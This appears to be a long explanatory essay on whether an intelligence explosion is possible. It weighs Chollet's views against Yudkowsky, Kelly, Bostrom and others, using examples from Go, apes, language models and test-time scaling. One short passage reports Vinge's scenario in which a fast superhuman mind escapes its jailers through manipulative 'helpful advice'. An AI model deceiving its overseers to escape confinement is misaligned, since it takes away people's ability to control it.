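The rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the first flip, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and 151/227, or about two thirds, after 150 heads and 75 tails. Yudkowsky estimated that for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, the rule would probably give around 3/4 within a dozen flips and close to 0.73 after a couple of hundred. Someone using the rule predicts the early flips slightly less well than someone who knows the bias in advance, but can also handle the 7% coin or any other.

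A person is more general still. If the flips keep repeating the pattern heads, tails, tails, the probability Laplace's rule gives for heads converges to 1/3 and never improves on that. A person notices the pattern and soon predicts every flip with near certainty.

Solomonoff induction, an idealised method named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, is at the top. It considers every computer program that could be generating the sequence and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, much as Legg and Hutter weight their environments. It discards programs as the data contradict them. Suppose the true program is 50 bits long, so it starts with a weight of $2^{-50}$ out of a total of at most 1. If the predictor always sides with the heavier group of surviving programs, each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true program always survives, so the predictor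 can make at most 50 mistakes, however long the sequence is. No computer can carry out the method, because it involves every possible program. The method is also not universal, because, as *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* observes, it does worse than chance forever on some strings of bits.

Yudkowsky called the ordering informal and claimed it only for large enough differences. A higher step on the ladder can still do worse than a lower one in some cases. People who watch a fair coin land heads several times in a row often feel that tails is due, a mistake that Laplace's rule never makes. But each step up does well in a much wider range of the environments that the real world is likely to produce, and usually loses little elsewhere. This is enough to answer Chollet's claim that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, because some problems include many others.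 The ladder does not show that engineers can build anything between the human and the ideal at the top. Yudkowsky's reason for expecting that they can was AlphaGo Zero, which is much weaker evidence than the mathematics.

### The Moon and the octopus again

Yudkowsky's best-known example against the claim that human intelligence is specialised is that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. Natural selection never prepared people for a place without air, but they manage there because the Moon has a good deal in common with the Earth at a deeper level. An electron has the same charge there as it had when someone last measured it, and past experience is still a guide to the future. Yudkowsky conceded that people would stop functioning in a universe where past experience was no guide, so they are not "absolutely general". Chollet could fairly reply that a lone human brain did not get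 to the Moon either, since it took a civilisation to produce the rockets and spacesuits. This would shift the argument from how specialised the brain is to how much it owes to its surroundings.

The Moon example shows how far "the problem of being human" can stretch. It now includes calculus, heart surgery and the design of computer chips, none of which existed when the brain evolved. If one speciality can include all of these, a machine with the same speciality and more skill would meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Chollet's phrase is therefore true of people only in a sense that does not refute Good's argument.

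Yudkowsky thought it was an open empirical question whether a human brain could learn to control an octopus's body, and he used his predictors to separate two possible answers. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the rule that always predicts 0.73, in which case it could never learn a new body. Or it might be like a Laplace predictor that begins as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That predictor also starts at $73/100=0.73$, but it updates with each flip. After a thousand flips of the coin that lands heads 7% of the time, 70 of them heads, its estimate would be $143/1100$, or 0.13, and still falling. Chollet's list of human reflexes and expectations shows that the brain has a starting point, but not which kind of predictor the brain resembles.

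Even if movement is as inflexible as Chollet supposed, reasoning may not be. Yudkowsky expected that people at a console could learn to control an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. He added that they could also use Keras, Chollet's own software library, to train a program to work the arms. He warned that although any learner needs some experience of a new problem, it does not follow that it needs a great deal. For example, a machine that mastered an octopus's body in three days would hardly support Chollet's essay.

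The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a middle position. On the blog Windows on Theory, he wrote that Aaronson's comments had led him to expect to dislike the essay, but that he agreed with parts of it, though not with its title. He too was uneasy about the emphasis on "intelligence". He said that an algorithm already outperformed most people on IQ tests, and that another would surely soon reach an IQ of 300 or whatever the maximum is. He agreed with Chollet that the individuals who changed history seldom did so by intelligence alone, and cited the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis as a case where intelligence was not enough.

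But Barak also argued that because *Homo sapiens* has made significant progress in 200,000 years, anyone who could simulate average humans in larger numbers and at higher speed would speed up scientific discovery. This argument does not depend on human intelligence being general, since the simulated minds would be exactly as specialised as people are. Barak expected progress to come from people continually using better tools to make still better ones, rather than from such simulations. Unlike Chollet, he thought this process was already accelerating. He saw a nontrivial chance that people would create a technology that destroyed them, but doubted that it helped to imagine the technology as a new species.

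### Chollet's definition of 2019

Two years after the essay, Chollet published a long paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which he set out what he thought intelligence is. He distinguished it from skill. A chess program may have great skill because programmers filled it with chess knowledge or because it played millions of games, and neither tells anyone how it would cope with a different game. He defined intelligence instead, in words that ARC Prize, the organisation that runs competitions based on his tests, reproduces on its website, as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Without its technical refinements, his formula amounts to this:

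$$\text{intelligence}\approx\text{average over the tasks in the scope of}\;\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}.$$

Priors are the information the system has about the task before it starts, and experience is the information it gains from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the practice covered, and it is zero if a solution that fits the practice examples also solves the test. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a new card game, so an observer who only watched them play would see no difference. Skill and difficulty both equal 1. The first program has priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.2, and scores 2.5. The second has the same priors but needs experience of 0.8, and scores 1.

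The scope is the part of the definition that bears on generality. Legg and Hutter averaged over every computable environment. Chollet required the person measuring intelligence to state which tasks count, and he was interested in roughly the range of tasks that people can handle.

To test for intelligence in this sense, he created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI. Each task consists of a few pairs of small coloured grids, an input and its output, and one more input without an output. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs and use it to produce the missing grid, with every cell correct. For example, the inputs might show green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with gaps, and the outputs might be the same except that the closed outlines are filled with yellow. A person usually sees after two or three pairs that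 the rule is to fill in enclosed spaces, and can then apply it to outlines of quite different shapes. The next task has a different rule, so memorising this one is of little use.

Chollet designed the tasks to rely on priors as close as he could get to those people are born with, such as the ideas that objects persist and that things can be counted. The tasks require no language and no knowledge learned at school. This design makes the comparison with people fairer, because everyone starts with similar knowledge. It also builds the specialisation of the human mind into the test, so a creature that evolved without any notion of objects might do badly even if it learned well.

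In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker likes his definition very much. Another accepts that efficiency in gaining skill is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that so sprawling an idea reduces to it. This doubt matters to the argument about superintelligence because Good and Bostrom defined their machines by what they can do. A machine that needed a million times as much practice as a medical student could still become the best surgeon in the world, and engineers could copy it. Such a machine could count towards superintelligence in Good and Bostrom's sense while scoring poorly by Chollet's definition.

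There are also doubts about the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark tied to one class of abstraction puzzle may measure aptitude at those puzzles rather than general intelligence. An accuracy score also leaves out the efficiency that the definition is about. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the corpus, reports that systems of similar accuracy differ in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand. However, that figure comes from an analysis of cost and performance, and a system's running cost is not the same as its priors and experience.

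### Refinement or retreat?

Chollet's paper refines the essay but keeps its main thesis about people, that human intelligence has its own priors and its own range of problems. He still rejected any notion of general intelligence that covers all possible problems. On the podcast, he also repeated the essay's other objections to an intelligence explosion, including the claim that improving one part of a system only exposes a bottleneck elsewhere.

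Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence is a retreat from his earlier essay on the point that matters most to the debate. In the essay, he went from "no intelligence is universal" to "there is no such thing as general intelligence", and used that conclusion to argue against the prospect of a machine that is simply smarter than people. The 2019 definition makes generality a matter of degree within a stated scope. ARC Prize accordingly defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can match "the learning efficiency of humans", which would make little sense if general intelligence did not exist. The formula also doesn't cap scores at the human level. A machine that learned the same tasks to the same standard from half the priors and half the experience would score twice as high as a person. Chollet had other reasons for doubting an explosion, but after 2019 specialisation could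 no longer be one of the main ones.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, return to the question of whether humans are truly general, and argue that developers should give up generality as a goal. They would rather aim for systems that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also do tasks that people cannot. Chollet and Kelly had cited specialisation as a reason to doubt that a superhuman mind would arrive, but Goldfeder and colleagues present it as the way to achieve superhuman performance. If a single system met their definition, Bostrom would have little reason not to call it a superintelligence. If it took thousands of separate systems, each trained for its own job, the outcome would be closer to what Kelly predicted.

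No theorem settles which of these is easier to build, so the question is empirical. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that the no-free-lunch theorems are uninteresting, because a mind that performs well in most environments would be enough. But it suggests that generalising might still be very hard. Institutions and people with computers come closer to generality than individuals do, yet they also have blind spots. People usually explain these by local causes, such as bad incentives or awkward software, but the post suggests they may be symptoms of one underlying difficulty. Someone who suspects this can accept all of Yudkowsky's ladder and still expect each rung above the human to be far harder to reach than the one before.

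## Does intelligence depend on body, environment and culture?

Chollet thought that believers in an intelligence explosion overlook how much people's achievements depend on things outside their own brains. Astronauts, for example, reached the Moon in rockets that no single person could have designed or built. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that such believers treat intelligence as a property of a brain alone, much as height is a property of a building. In his view, it emerges from a brain, a body and an environment together, and nobody can define it without all three.

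This is often called the situated view of intelligence. As an argument against an explosion, it runs as follows.

1. A mind develops only through a body and a society.
2. Most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in language, tools and institutions.
3. Improving one brain while everything else stays the same therefore changes little.

Chollet compared the brain to a factory conveyor belt, which the owner cannot simply speed up to produce more goods.

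The conclusion doesn't follow from the previous two statements alone. Let $B$ be the quality of a brain, $E$ the richness of its surroundings and $A$ what its owner can achieve. If $A=B\times E$, a brain with no surroundings achieves nothing, but doubling $B$ in any given surroundings still doubles $A$. Chollet's conclusion requires something closer to $A=\min(B,E)$, where the scarcer ingredient sets the limit, and it requires the surroundings to be scarcer. He did write that the environment, not the brain, is currently the bottleneck. Neither formula is a serious model of a mind, but the two sides disagree about which is closer to the truth.

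### Feral children and castaways

Chollet's starkest example was feral children. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild effectively become animals, and can no longer acquire language or human behaviour when they return to civilisation. He admitted that the evidence is scarce. It is also hard to interpret, because hunger and neglect also do damage, and there is seldom any record of the child's earlier health. Still, hardly anyone doubts that children need other people to learn to speak.

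Yudkowsky accepted this in his MIRI reply but argued that it does not show how much information a child takes from its surroundings, or whether an engineer could supply that information in another way. The part of the brain that handles vision also fails to develop properly without light in childhood, although much of its structure is inherited. Genes tend to rely on whatever is always present, and human children have nearly always grown up among other humans, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them. Engineers may still be able to build what evolution did not, as they did with wheeled vehicles.

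Chollet also imagined a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. In his Idle Words talk, Cegłowski made a similar point with *Gilligan's Island*, a 1960s American television comedy about castaways. The Professor, a great scientist, can make a radio out of coconuts, but the group never manages to build a boat. Cegłowski thought that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make microchips again.

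The chip designers still have their knowledge but have lost the factories, the purified silicon and the suppliers. The person born 10,000 years ago lacks the knowledge too. An AI system in a data centre has neither problem, since it can have a library of human knowledge and can contact people who make things for money. The island example is a better objection to stories in which a machine quickly stops needing the human economy. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently intelligent agent could design proteins and build its own machinery from them, but that answer assumes much of the power that Cegłowski doubted.

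In all of these examples, ability collapses when the surroundings are taken away, as both formulas predict. Choosing between the formulas requires keeping the surroundings the same and changing the brain.

### Children and apes

Apes that live among people provide an approximate test of how much intelligence depends on environment. They share some of our surroundings, but none of them has learned algebra. Yudkowsky repeatedly made this point, arguing that chimpanzees also depend on their context, yet humans became much smarter than chimpanzees. The best reply, drawn from research on cultural evolution, is that humans differ from apes mainly in their talent for learning from one another.

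The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that our species owes its success to know-how that accumulates over generations, much of which no individual could have invented and many users don't understand. One of his examples is the explorers Burke and Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local people ate, but didn't prepare it in the local way, which removes much of its toxicity, and they died. A companion whom the local people took in survived. The explorers were capable and had strong reasons to find a solution, but they needed a method of preparation that had taken other people generations to develop.

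In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested the idea on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but were years away from starting school. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia and had grown up in close contact with human carers. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Some tasks tested understanding of the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward when its container moved. Others tested social skills, such as following someone's gaze or learning a trick by watching. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have outperformed the apes by about the same margin on both kinds of task.

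| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children did as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall, though they were far worse at using a stick, and they got about twice as many of the social tasks right. The biggest gap was in learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children have special skills for absorbing what their group knows, and that these skills make most of the later differences possible. Like Chollet, they expected a child who grew up outside any culture to develop few distinctively human abilities, but their experiment could not test that.

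The result is less decisive than it looks. The children also did better than the apes at three physical tasks that required judging a cause before acting, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues accepted that humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so a general human advantage could still appear later in childhood despite the equal scores. The battery may also be poor at detecting general ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave it to 18 macaques and baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, and the monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of apes, which have much bigger brains. The title of another study, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*,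 reports a similar finding about birds.

The ability to learn from others may be connected to individual intelligence. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo animals of two closely related species under similar conditions. The Sumatran species, which is more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean one. The researchers suggest that evolution favoured animals that learn well from others, and that this also improved their ability to learn alone.

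This research supports Chollet's claim that human ability depends on accumulated culture, but it counts against his conclusion. The chimpanzees had also grown up in close contact with people, and they scored about as well as the children on the physical tasks. Yet few could learn a solution by watching someone demonstrate it. A difference between brains gave humans access to culture, with enormous effects. A machine that could absorb culture much better than people can might bring another such change.

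### How long must a machine's childhood be?

Cegłowski thought that even a brilliant machine would have to develop slowly. People are born helpless and need years of contact with the world and other people before they can think well. An AI might develop faster, but events in the world unfold over seconds or longer, and the first AI would have only humans to learn from, at a human pace. He added that more intelligent animals have longer childhoods, so an AI might need human care for decades.

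Showing that intelligence needs some experience does not show how much it needs, as Yudkowsky had argued about the octopus. He also pointed out that every newborn human has to start from nothing, whereas programmers can copy what a program has learned. A machine would therefore need to go through childhood only once. An 18-year-old has lived for about 158,000 hours, and a thousand copies of a program running in parallel could gather that much experience in less than a week, if they had some way to pool it. But some things can't be learned this way, such as how a friendship changes over ten years, because each copy would see only a few days of one.

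### AlphaGo Zero and the closed world of Go

Go was Yudkowsky's best evidence because the game has its own culture. Masters learn as children from stronger players and study past games. Yudkowsky doubted that even the most talented person could reinvent all of this alone and then beat a professional. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), researchers first trained early versions of AlphaGo to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, and the program then improved by playing against itself.

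AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games. Google DeepMind (2017) announced that after three days of self-play it had won 100 games to 0 against the version that defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and Quanta Magazine credited it with advanced strategies that human players had never discovered. At least in Go, a machine could surpass human players without learning from their games. Yudkowsky supported extending this lesson to reasoning in general by noting that human civilisation also had to teach itself, since it didn't learn from aliens.

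Critics can answer that Go is a closed world with fixed rules and clear winners, unlike running a company or bringing up a child. When Fridman raised AlphaGo, Chollet allowed that explosive growth was probably possible "to some extent" within one specific field. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, has since conceded much of the critics' point. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that programs of this type did not move from closed problems with one precise reward to the open-ended problems of the real world.

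AlphaGo Zero needed a lot of experience. It played millions of games in its three days of training, and a person playing ten games a day would need about 270 years to play one million. The program is therefore a counterexample to Cegłowski's argument from childhood only for subjects that a computer can simulate quickly and accurately.

Yudkowsky also questioned how much a crowd adds to a single mind. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky inferred that human groups pool their thinking badly, because speech carries so little information, and that a machine might outdo civilisation without matching its huge numbers. But Kasparov had learned from centuries of recorded chess, so he was drawing on civilisation too.

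### Language models and the human record

Large language models are a better test of the situated view than Go programs are. Developers first train them on an enormous amount of human writing, so they learn from much of recorded culture but have no childhood and usually no body.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that these models are like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others know, and that people misunderstand the models when they picture them as intelligent agents. A language model condenses a vast amount of text imperfectly, much as a market price reduces information about supply and demand to one figure and loses most of the detail. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the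 model's answers during training.

Gopnik is a psychologist who studies how children learn. The article starts from much the same account of human success as Henrich's. People learn from each other, but someone has to discover things first, by acting on the world and revising beliefs when the evidence changes. Farrell and colleagues think that language models lack this ability and that making them bigger will not give it to them. They accept that some future artificial system might have it, since human brains do. They compare the models to print and markets, but do not think this makes the models unimportant, because print and markets helped to transform whole societies.

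If language models get their abilities from human writing, Chollet was right that a great deal of human ability lies outside individual brains. A fairly simple learning method, applied to the written record, produced systems that can explain a legal document or write a working program. But this also undermines his conclusion that a superhuman brain in a human body would do no better than a smart person of today. He reached that conclusion partly because everyone has to acquire culture slowly, through an upbringing. A language model takes in more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and its developers can then run as many copies as they have computers for, so culture is a much weaker bottleneck for it.

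Language models also give some evidence on whether the brain matters once the surroundings are fixed. In August 2025, five months after the *Science* article, Farrell acknowledged that the models had "certainly improved on various metrics", in a post that New Savanna reproduced as *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025). Humanity's written record had hardly changed since the article. Developers may have bought more expert examples or used existing text better, but some of the improvement probably came from the models themselves and how developers trained them, which fits the product formula better than the bottleneck.

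The claim that models are not agents has held up less well than the claim about culture. Farrell and Shalizi repeat it in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they say that seeing large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error. Their view fits a model trained only to continue human text better than one that developers have also trained by trial and error. Silver and Sutton describe systems that write code, run it and learn from the results, and others that operate a computer through the same screen and controls as a person. Most of these systems' starting knowledge still comes from human writing, but they also act on an environment and get feedback on whether they were wrong.

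Chollet's point that civilisation, rather than any individual, solves the biggest problems does not rule out machines either. Yudkowsky thought it made little difference whether a superhuman system was one agent or a hundred working together. Farrell and colleagues themselves suggest building "society-like" groups of models that debate and combine their perspectives. Such a group would have some of the advantages of a civilisation, and its members could exchange information much faster than people can talk.

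### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton argue that imitating humans can give a system many human abilities but probably cannot take it far beyond them in important fields, because new theorems and technologies are by definition not in the data. They add that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the high-quality text that could still improve a strong model. Relying on human approval also limits a system, because if an expert judges a plan before anyone tries it, the system cannot learn that an idea the expert dislikes would have worked.

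They imagine a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem by spirits in nature. A model trained on thought from 1,000 years ago might have explained it by God, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. The example is a machine version of Chollet's gifted person of 10,000 years ago. They agree with him that a mind cannot get far ahead of its surroundings by thinking alone, but they see this as an engineering problem. They want agents that learn continuously over months or years and take their rewards from measured results, such as exam marks or the strength of a material.

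Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more using software that checks every step. Mathematics is a much larger field than Go and one of the great achievements of human culture, so this is a serious reply to the view that a machine can only repeat what people have written. But a computer can check a formal proof quickly and without error, and the same kind of checking made Go easy to learn.

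In a June 2025 lecture in Singapore, Sutton defined experience as "the data you get when you interact with the world" (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025). How fast a machine can get such data varies greatly by subject. A machine can check within seconds whether its code runs. Silver and Sutton's other examples are slower: a health assistant that follows someone's sleep and diet for many months, and a tutor that adapts to a language student over months or years. Cegłowski's claim that an AI must learn on human timescales looks wrong for programming but roughly right for these examples. Running more copies of the machine helps only in part. If a treatment takes five years to show its effect, a machine that follows a million patients will measure the effect far more precisely than one doctor could, but it will still have to wait five years.

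## Is a faster mind a more intelligent mind?

Electronic components work millions of times faster than neurons, so a machine that thought the way people do might think much faster. Writers on both sides of the debate have asked whether speed alone would make it more intelligent.

### Vinge's dog

The mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge raised the question in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine themselves confined to a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the jailers' time. Vinge had little doubt that after some years of thought the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

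Vernor Vinge called a mind that is human in everything but speed "weakly superhuman." Strong superhumanity, as he used the term, meant more than extra speed. To explain the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

In 2016 Walsh turned this remark into his first objection to the singularity, the "fast thinking dog" argument. Believers point out that silicon is faster than the brain and that Moore's law keeps widening the gap. Walsh replied that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He added that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, and he doubted that a higher clock speed could replace them. He also quoted Pinker's remark that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

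This is a good objection to anyone who expects faster chips alone to produce intelligence. It is much weaker against Vinge, who added that a cleverly rewired dog might be different once it ran at high speed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* replies to Walsh that an AI might have more powerful mental representations than people do, as well as greater speed. It adds that a sped-up emulation of a human brain would start with human abilities, including the ability to play chess. Bostrom also wrote, in an essay for the website Edge, that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, might matter even more than processing speed.

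### Speed, numbers and quality

In his book, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do intellectual work that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, compares them to three ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

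Bostrom thought that the three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks but could all eventually do the same ones, because each could create the others. This is plausible for minds that can already do research, but a dog that thought faster, or a large pack of dogs, would not invent a better mind.

A mind that runs ten times as fast as a person can usually replace ten people, because it can do their jobs one after another and doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. Adding people is a poorer substitute for speed, because it helps only with work that people can divide. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online, which a person at ten times normal speed would do in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people would be only a bit faster than one. The main advantage of a group is that its members know different things and try different approaches, although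 one fast mind could also try several approaches in turn.

A member of the reading group doubted that adding scientists helps much. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. He blamed the scientific community's inability to absorb so many findings. Another member thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Both explanations fit the count, which was not online for others to check. A single fast mind might avoid the problem of absorbing findings across a community, but the lack of easy discoveries would still slow it down.

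It is harder to say when speed can replace quality. In theory it always can, because a patient person with enough paper could carry out any computer program by hand. But a modern AI chip performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a person doing one a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its work. The person would also need the right program, which is the difficult part.

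Kelly used a similar point against the believers, who argue that all sufficiently powerful computers are equivalent, so silicon can run a human mind. Kelly objected that the equivalence holds only with unlimited time and memory, and that in real time very different machines are good at different kinds of thinking. He concluded that only something very like brain tissue would think in a very human-like way. He was right about the theory, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. How fast a computer can imitate a brain depends on how many operations it takes to imitate a neuron well enough, which has to be measured. And if real time matters as much as Kelly says, a machine that does human work a thousand times faster has an important advantage over people, even if it understands nothing that they don't.

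### When more time helps

Thinking for longer helps most when a mind can search for an answer and recognise it on sight. For example, a six-digit combination lock has a million codes. Without understanding locks, someone who tries one code a second will open it within 12 days, and someone a thousand times faster will open it within 17 minutes.

More generally, suppose that each attempt at a problem has a probability $q$ of success, that the attempts are independent, and that the solver can tell when one has worked. The probability of solving the problem within $k$ attempts is

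$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

If $q$ is 1%, at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds 63% of the time, and at least one of five hundred succeeds 99% of the time, so further attempts add almost nothing. If $q$ is zero, as it is for the dog at the chessboard, no number of attempts will help.

People can be in a similar position when they lack a concept. Yudkowsky wrote in his MIRI reply to Chollet that someone in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner could not have predicted that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. Thinking faster would not have helped them pick this design out of a pile of others. But people eventually discovered the relation, through experiments as well as thought, so a missing concept is not always a permanent barrier.

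Extra time can even do harm if the solver cannot check the answers. Suppose a program gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. Someone who asks once has a 30% chance of getting the right answer, but someone who asks a thousand times and takes the most common answer will almost certainly be wrong.

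### Language models that think for longer

Many recent language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much effort a model makes. Researchers call this test-time scaling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, defines it as using extra computation after training to answer a particular query, by reasoning for longer, making several attempts, or searching and checking. Speed matters more for these systems than Walsh's dog example suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the faster a model produces tokens, the fragments of words it reads and writes, the more reasoning it can do in the same time.

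Extra computation does improve language models' results on reasoning problems. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) had eight openly available models generate more than 30 billion tokens on four sets of such problems. They compared several ways of using the extra computation, such as taking a majority vote among many answers or keeping only the most promising lines of reasoning. No method was best in every case, but for each type of model, the best method's results kept improving as the amount of computation grew.

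A steady rise can still become very slow. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines their results on a range of tasks into an Intelligence Index. Its *SpaceXAI* page gives the following figures for two models from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

| Model and effort setting | Index score | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, low | 31 | 10.3 | $2.92 |
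| Grok 4.7, high | 35 | 20.5 | $6.18 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 35 | 25.0 | $7.77 |
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 31 | 12.4 | $4.68 |

Grok 4.7 gained four points when it spent twice as long on each task, but another four and a half minutes made no difference to its rounded score, though an average can hide gains on particular tasks. At its lowest setting, Grok 4.7 matched Grok 4.6 at its highest, in less time and for about 60% of the cost. Whatever SpaceXAI changed between the two versions raised the score as much as the older model's extra thinking did.

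Developers therefore have to decide how to divide computation between training a better model and letting a weaker one think for longer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) treats these two choices as one problem. Training a model with $N$ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. The study counts another $2Nk$ operations for drawing $k$ answers. Halving $N$ and doubling $D$ leaves the training computation unchanged but halves the computation per answer, so the model can make twice as many attempts with the same total computation. The study found that developers who plan to draw many answers should train much smaller models on much more data than the usual rules recommend, and that this still held after further training on example answers.

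The best way to divide computation between training and answering also depends on the task. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a system draws several candidate answers and a second program scores them. Drawing more answers was a better use of computation than more training when the scoring was reliable and the task was easy enough, but the advantage shrank as the task became harder. *Agentic Large Language Models* likewise reports that a smaller model can beat a larger one on difficult reasoning problems if it uses its thinking time well, though this depends on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers.

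These findings support a weaker version of Walsh's argument. Unlike a dog at a chessboard, the small models that beat larger ones have some chance of success on each attempt because of their training. Longer thinking can turn a small chance into a large one. When a problem is so hard that a model has almost no chance of solving it, better training is likely to help more than extra time.

### Thinkism

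Kelly's objection to "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of thinking holds back progress, applies even to a mind of the highest quality. Bostrom came close to that belief in his answer to a 2009 question from Edge, writing that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation.

Kelly replied that nobody could work out how the human body functions just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it. Scientists need experiments, which produce contradictory data and lead to more experiments. In biology these take days, months or years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists have to build enormous machines to find out how subatomic particles behave. Kelly wrote that even if the best physicists became a thousand times smarter, without a collider "they will know nothing new".

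That last claim is too strong, because old data can yield new knowledge. In 1915 Einstein used general relativity to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. But the theory also predicted how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight, and astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to measure that. If Einstein had thought faster, he might have finished the theory earlier, but testing this prediction would still have required waiting for an eclipse.

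Believers might answer that a superhuman machine would simulate its experiments. Kelly objected that a simulation runs faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out, and that a complete simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. He added that researchers also have to test the simulation against reality, which takes calendar time. Both points are fair, but a useful simulation need not be complete. Weather forecasters leave out almost every detail of the atmosphere and still predict the next day's rain.

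Kelly accepted that simulations can speed up research by narrowing the possibilities. Suppose one of 1,000 chemicals will work as a drug, and a laboratory can test ten at a time, with each test taking a month. On average, it will need about 50 months to find the drug. If a computer model first rules out 90% of the useless chemicals, the average falls to about five months, even though each test still takes a month. A better mind can therefore choose experiments more wisely and save time that a merely faster mind can't.

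Kelly expected AI to make discovery significantly faster but denied that it would make discovery instant. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the work in each field is thinking.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for this problem, named after Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of a job's total time goes on thinking, and that the thinking becomes $s$ times faster while everything else stays the same. The job then takes $(1-p)+p/s$ of its original time, so the overall speed-up is

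$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagined speeding up the brains of AI researchers 1,000 times, in a virtual world where they had access to computers but could do no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress in AI might then be 50 times faster. Putting $s=1000$ and $S=50$ into the formula gives $p=0.981$, so thinking would have to take up about 98% of the researchers' time. If it took up 80%, progress would be only about 5 times as fast, and if it took up half, about twice as fast. With $p=0.981$, even infinitely fast brains would make progress only about 53 times as fast.

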